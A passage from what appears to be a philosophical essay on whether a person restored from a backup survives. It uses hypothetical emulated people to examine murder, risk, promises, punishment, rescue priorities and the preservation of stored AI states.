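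We can't tell whose loss is greater just by counting memories. Ines has lost far more of them than Tom, but if one night at the observatory was like the next, she may still remember a thousand similar nights from before the save. None of Tom's older memories can replace the memory of his first evening with the woman he wanted to marry. I think most people would be inclined to consider Tom's three weeks the greater loss.

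 But Ines could fairly object that six years of her life are gone, however dull they look to other people.

The measures can also rank two possible restorations of the same person differently. Suppose the operators recover part of Ada's July state from the burnt machine and can combine it with the March state in two ways. The first way would produce a woman with all of Ada's memories up to the fire, but the character and feelings Ada had in March. She would remember the quarrel but be puzzled that it had upset her. The second would produce a woman with Ada's July character and feelings, but no memories from after 1 March. She would be cold towards her brother without knowing why. The first woman preserves more of Ada if we count memories, but the second preserves more if we count values and attachments.

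Parfit gives weight to what people think of their own future features, but asking Ada which woman she would prefer may not settle the question, because her answer could depend on when she is asked. On 31 July, she might choose the woman who is still angry, because she thinks her brother behaved badly and does not want to become someone who shrugs it off. On 1 March, she was fond of him and would surely have chosen the woman who still was. Her operators could follow either preference, but the change between them is part of what they are trying to measure.

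## Killing, promises, punishment and rescue when a stored state exists

Suppose somebody started the fire on purpose. A court will have to decide what to charge him with, even if philosophers still disagree about whether the woman of 8 August is Ada. Her creditors, her employer and the firefighters who choose which building to enter first also have decisions to make.

### Murder with a backup

*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* asks whether killing a backed-up person is murder, and whether it matters if the backup is ten days or ten years old. If restoration makes a new person, the killing is murder regardless of the backup's age, because Ada is dead and starting a successor does not undo that. If Ada is a type, and the March state is close enough to count as her, the arsonist has killed nobody as long as one good copy remains. He has committed a serious crime other than murder by destroying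 a machine and five months of her life.

The case is harder for people who think survival depends on psychological continuity. The woman who wakes is not psychologically continuous with the Ada in the fire, so strictly speaking the arsonist ended that Ada's life. But a follower of Parfit would add that a recent backup preserves most of what matters in survival, which makes the killing much less bad than an ordinary one. If death comes in degrees, perhaps courts should grade this crime as they already grade injuries, though someone would have to decide how old a backup must be before the sentence changes.

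Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the emulation roadmap, leans towards a graded view. His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) surveys the technology's moral problems, and he discusses backups in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. He says there that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it irreversibly stops a person's experience and identity. Emulated people could have "partial deaths", losing only the memories since their last backup, which seem less bad to him. But Ada's death is reversible only if the woman who wakes is Ada, so we can't use its reversibility as evidence that she is.

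In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) also side with survival, though tentatively and mostly without argument. They propose that an emulation can constitute survival for the person emulated, much like regaining consciousness after a coma. They also propose that "teleporting" from one computer to another can satisfy a person's interest in surviving and, if she consents, need not be wrong. The arsonist did not ask for Ada's consent, so even if she survived, he forced on her something she might have let her operators do.

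A court could also consider what the arsonist was entitled to believe. A man who fires a gun into a house he thinks is probably empty has done something very wrong even if nobody is home. Philosophers disagree about cases like Ada's, so an arsonist who knows about the backup still takes a large risk of killing someone. That risk is enough to condemn him, but it doesn't settle the charge, because courts usually treat a shot that hits nobody differently from one that kills.

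The same question arises on a larger scale when operators routinely delete people. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company erases her memories when she makes undesirable choices, rolls her back to more productive states and routinely deletes copies of her. Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive having her memories erased, but they argue that deleting a whole copy leaves no remnant of the person, so the company has probably destroyed many people.

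That would mean a person survives a rollback but not a deletion, which contradicts the rollback argument. A deleted Ada has left a remnant only if a stored state counts as one, and people who disagree about restoration disagree about whether it does.

In another of Schwitzgebel's cases, Shriya's successor falls into a lasting depression. She ends her life in the hope that a third Shriya, started from a state saved before the depression, will find a happier way to live. If restoration is a kind of forgetting, she has chosen a drastic treatment that erases some of her memories, but if it makes a new person, she has killed herself and arranged for somebody else to take over her life. Pausing the depressed process and keeping its final state would be safer than deleting it, because her operators could restart it if a better treatment appeared. By then, however, the third Shriya might object to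 sharing her home.

Suppose the March state was damaged and the woman restored from it wakes on 8 August confused and frightened. The operators would like to stop her and try again from a cleaner copy of the disk. MercatorNet quotes Sandberg's principle that if we may not pull the plug on a human in some condition, we may not do it to an emulation in the same condition. He told Live Science that it is uncertain whether researchers could put such a person into storage while they made a better version. On any view that accepts she is conscious, the operators have a patient to care for as well as a technical fault to fix.

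### The price of a parachute jump

Schwitzgebel suggests that having a backup may be why Shriya was so willing to parachute. Suppose Ada can make a similar jump in July, in a robot body that carries her machine, with a 1% chance that the landing destroys it. She expects to live another 40 years, and her backup is five months (153 days) old. Her expected loss is the chance of destruction multiplied by what destruction would cost her:

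- If restoration is replacement: 0.01 × 40 years = 0.4 years, or about 146 days.
- If restoration is forgetting: 0.01 × 153 days = about 1.5 days.
- If she gives replacement a 10% chance of being the truth: (0.10 × 146) + (0.90 × 1.5) = about 16 days.

Replacement, which she considers unlikely, accounts for 14.6 of those 16 days. The two possibilities contribute equally only if her credence in replacement falls to about 1%. At even odds, which is closer to how philosophers divide over the teletransporter, her expected loss is about 74 days.

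The backup still helps her a great deal, since without one she would risk 146 days whatever she believed about restoration. But making a fresh backup on the morning of the jump would save her only about 1.4 days, while a better parachute that halved the risk would save her eight. Someone with even a modest doubt about restoration should therefore buy the parachute first.

The calculation treats a day that Ada forgets as being as bad as a day she never lives. That probably overstates the harm of forgetting, because she did enjoy the cello lessons at the time, and a lower estimate of that harm would make the doubt matter even more. The calculation also assumes that a 1% chance of losing 40 years is no worse than a certain loss of 146 days, which a cautious person might deny.

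It leaves out other people. If restoration is replacement, Ada's brother might grieve for her even while having lunch with her successor. The successor would also get 40 years of life, and Ada may be glad of that. If she valued those years half as much as her own, the loss from replacement would fall by half.

A follower of Parfit would object to the 10%, because if the question is empty, Ada has nothing to be uncertain about. He could instead ask her how much worse restoration is than ordinary survival. If she thinks the woman who wakes will give her only 90% of what she wants from survival, she loses a tenth of 40 years, and the result is almost the same.

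### Deleting a backup she never needs

In Schwitzgebel's example, Dr. Evil deletes Shriya's backup. Nothing happens to her machine, and nobody notices. Schwitzgebel is sure that Dr. Evil wronged her by putting her at risk, but he asks how badly, and whether the wrong is more like assault or reckless endangerment.

If Dr. Evil destroys Ada's backup the night before her jump, he raises her expected loss from 16 days to 146. This is like removing the lifeboats from a ship that then reaches port safely. The passengers lost nothing, but he put their lives at risk. Assault is a poorer comparison, since he never touched her. If restoration makes a new person, the backup could never have saved Ada, so he did not endanger her by destroying it. He still destroyed something she cared about, like burning the only copy of her memoirs.

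It matters when he wipes the disk. Suppose he does it on 5 August, four days after the fire. If Ada is a type, he ends her life for good, even though no process is running. If restoration makes a new person, Ada is already dead and he only prevents somebody from coming into existence.

Sandberg also asked in the Live Science interview whether inactive backups would own a share of the original's property. It would be strange if they did, at least while the original is alive. A record on a disk cannot spend anything, and anyone who wanted a larger share for herself and her backups could make more backups.

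Emulated people would depend heavily on whoever controls the disks. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, defines you as vulnerable to someone if only he can supply something you need to flourish and he may withhold it as he likes. He quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system could erase or change an emulation, or copy it without leaving a trace. The more independent suppliers there are, the less vulnerable a person is to any one of them, and Chomanski concludes that competing institutions would protect emulated people better than a single central one. Ada might therefore keep copies with several unrelated companies, but each disk gives a thief another chance to start a second Ada. Bostrom and Shulman think pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping.

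Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculate how many copies indefinite survival requires. If each of N copies has a chance µ of being destroyed in a given period, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing all of them in that period is µᴺ. With a 1% risk each year, three copies reduce the yearly chance of total loss to one in a million. With any fixed number of copies, total loss becomes nearly certain over a long enough time. But the number needs to grow only logarithmically with time to give some chance of lasting forever. At 1% a year, adding one copy each time the elapsed time grows fifty-fold would be enough.

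The calculation assumes that operators replace lost copies quickly. Sandberg and Armstrong expect the main danger in practice to come from causes that strike every copy at once. They also assume that a restored entity has survived. On the successor view, their policy would give Ada an endless series of successors without extending her own life.

### Promises from the lost interval

In July, Shriya promises to give some lectures in China. Her successor does not remember this and dreads the idea. Schwitzgebel thinks that perhaps the successor should go if the backup was five months old, maybe not if it was five years old, and presumably not if she has come back as a child. He also assumes that the successor keeps Shriya's possessions, because others do not inherit after this sort of "death".

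Forgetting a promise does not normally cancel it. If the restored person is Ada with amnesia, she owes whatever Ada owed, and a contract signed five years ago would bind her as much as one signed in July. Schwitzgebel's sliding scale makes more sense if the age of the backup affects the degree to which she is the person who promised, or if it would be unkind to enforce a promise on somebody whose life has changed so much.

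A successor made no promise herself, but she may still take on some of Ada's obligations along with Ada's property, because heirs usually receive an estate only after its debts have been paid. Suppose Ada borrowed money in May to buy her cello. A successor who wants to keep the cello, or the flat, can hardly refuse to repay the loan. But she probably wouldn't have to give Ada's lectures in China, because a contract for personal service usually ends when the person who was to perform it dies.

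The restored woman will be unable to keep some promises, whether or not she counts as the person who made them. If Ada agreed in July to play the cello at a friend's wedding in September and the restored woman can't do it, the friend will have to find another cellist. Emulated people could avoid many of these disputes by stating in each contract what happens if one party has to be restored. They could also keep a list of their promises outside their own memories, so that restoration doesn't erase it.

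Sandberg points out that copying causes trouble for contracts even when nobody has lost any memories. If one party to a contract becomes two people, it is unclear whether the contract binds both, and unclear what happens if that person was married. If two women wake on 8 August, one of them can give a lecture that Ada promised in February, and the audience will have no complaint. If Ada had a husband, their marriage would be harder to sort out.

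### Crimes she cannot remember

Suppose Ada committed a robbery in July. The woman who wakes does not remember it and did not intend it on 1 March. Like Shriya's successor, she can use the parallel-running argument to say that another woman did it.

A reader of *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* replies that a rule excusing the restored person would be easy to exploit. Someone who doesn't mind whether she continues as she is or comes back from a backup could save her state, commit the crime and then have herself restored. The reader therefore feels strongly that the restored person must be punished.

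The loophole attracts only people who expect to survive restoration, as Walker's feuding inventors showed. If a robber used it, the restored woman would have the robber's beliefs from the time of the save, so she would probably agree that she was the robber. Punishing her therefore seems less unfair, though people can be mistaken about which crimes they committed.

If they are mistaken, the court is punishing a new person to deter other people's predecessors. That would be like jailing a daughter to discourage mothers from stealing. It might work, but most people would consider it unjust. The argument is also weaker when the fire is an accident, because few robbers plan on one. A court could hold the restored person responsible only if her predecessor arranged the loss, but robbers would then have a reason to make the loss look accidental. Taking back the money would remove part of the temptation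 without punishing anyone, since the restored woman has no better claim to it than an heir would.

The same reader suggests that if the culprit made many copies of herself, the court could divide the punishment among them, as long as the total outweighed what she expected to gain. Suppose ten copies each serve one year, instead of one woman serving ten. If the culprit cares about each copy a tenth as much as she cares about herself, this will deter her only as much as a single year in prison would. To deter her as much as before, the court would have to sentence each copy to ten years. The reader's rule works better if the copies also share the proceeds, because she would then discount the gain in the same way.

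Bostrom and Shulman note that we already hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did. They suggest that closely related digital minds might also share some rights and responsibilities, such as those involving intellectual property and reputation. Punishing one instance for another's robbery would go much further. They also warn that threats of personal punishment will not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a common goal, so authorities might have to act against the goal itself or against whoever created the minds.

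Most views can more easily assign responsibility for crimes from before the save, because the restored woman remembers them and a chain of continuity connects her to the woman who committed them. Only the successor view clearly excuses her. But if two women wake, a no-branching rule would imply that neither is the criminal, so a murderer could escape responsibility by duplicating herself. Walker argues in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* that any account of identity that rules out such splitting is deeply problematic, especially for theories of criminal punishment.

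His solution is to treat both women as tokens of one criminal, which keeps the murderer from escaping punishment. It helps less with the July robbery. If the type is broad enough for the woman of 8 August to be guilty, then a woman started in March who had spent the whole summer across town would be guilty too.

### Whom to rescue

Schwitzgebel imagines a fire in which firefighters can save either two ordinary humans or Shriya and her companion Alaleh, who have backups from seven months ago. He thinks they should probably save the humans, but he is less sure what they should do if the backups are ten years old or date from childhood.

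On the successor view, the backups should make no difference, because all four people face death. If restoration is forgetting, the humans stand to lose everything and the other two only seven months. Firefighters who are unsure can use the method Ada used for her jump. Suppose each of the four would otherwise live another 40 years, and the firefighters think there is a 10% chance that restoration is replacement. Leaving a human behind loses 40 years. Leaving Shriya behind loses an expected (0.10 × 40) + (0.90 × 7/12), or about 4.5 years.

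By that reckoning, they should save one human rather than eight people with recent backups, but nine such people rather than one human. If the backups are ten years old, the loss from leaving each person rises to 13 years, and they should save four such people rather than one human. Many people would be uncomfortable letting eight neighbours burn based on a guess about metaphysics.

Preferring the humans need not mean that Shriya counts for less. Bostrom and Shulman say that two beings with the same moral status can deserve different treatment when they have different interests at stake. Their example is giving a life-saving treatment to a younger person because she will benefit more.

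But a policy of rescuing people without backups first, even if it seems fair in a single fire, may not seem fair over a lifetime. Schwitzgebel asks whether health care for ordinary humans should receive larger subsidies than equally costly maintenance for artificial people. He points out that if people without backups always come first, being irreplaceable becomes a source of privilege, and people with backups never have fully equal rights. Such a policy would also give emulated people a reason to go without backups or to hide the ones they have.

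### Keeping states for later

Schwitzgebel also asks whether society owes people like Shriya safe storage, perhaps with subsidies for those who cannot afford it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend something similar for today's most advanced AI systems, in case anyone later wants to revive them and improve their lives. Ideally, developers would save the full state of every running system at every step, but this would probably cost too much, so Bostrom and Shulman would settle for saving each system's final state. They suggest that developers might reasonably spend around 0.1% of a system's budget on storage. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights, or learned numerical settings, of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, though the weights contain no record of individual conversations.

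If even the final states are too expensive to keep, Bostrom and Shulman propose storing enough information to recompute them exactly, including every input that affected the system as it ran. Ada's operators could have kept the March state, the update rule, and a log of her sensory input and any random noise in the process after the save. They could then have rerun the five months and stopped on 31 July. She would be able to play the cello and would still be angry with her brother.

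However, somebody would have to live through those months again, and Bostrom and Shulman believe that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. The repeated quarrel would hurt as much as the first. The rerun also might not satisfy people who think that survival requires the right kind of cause. The woman's mind would match the July Ada's perfectly, but it would have developed from the March state and the log. The July Ada would have influenced it only through the replies preserved in the log, such as her brother's side of the argument.
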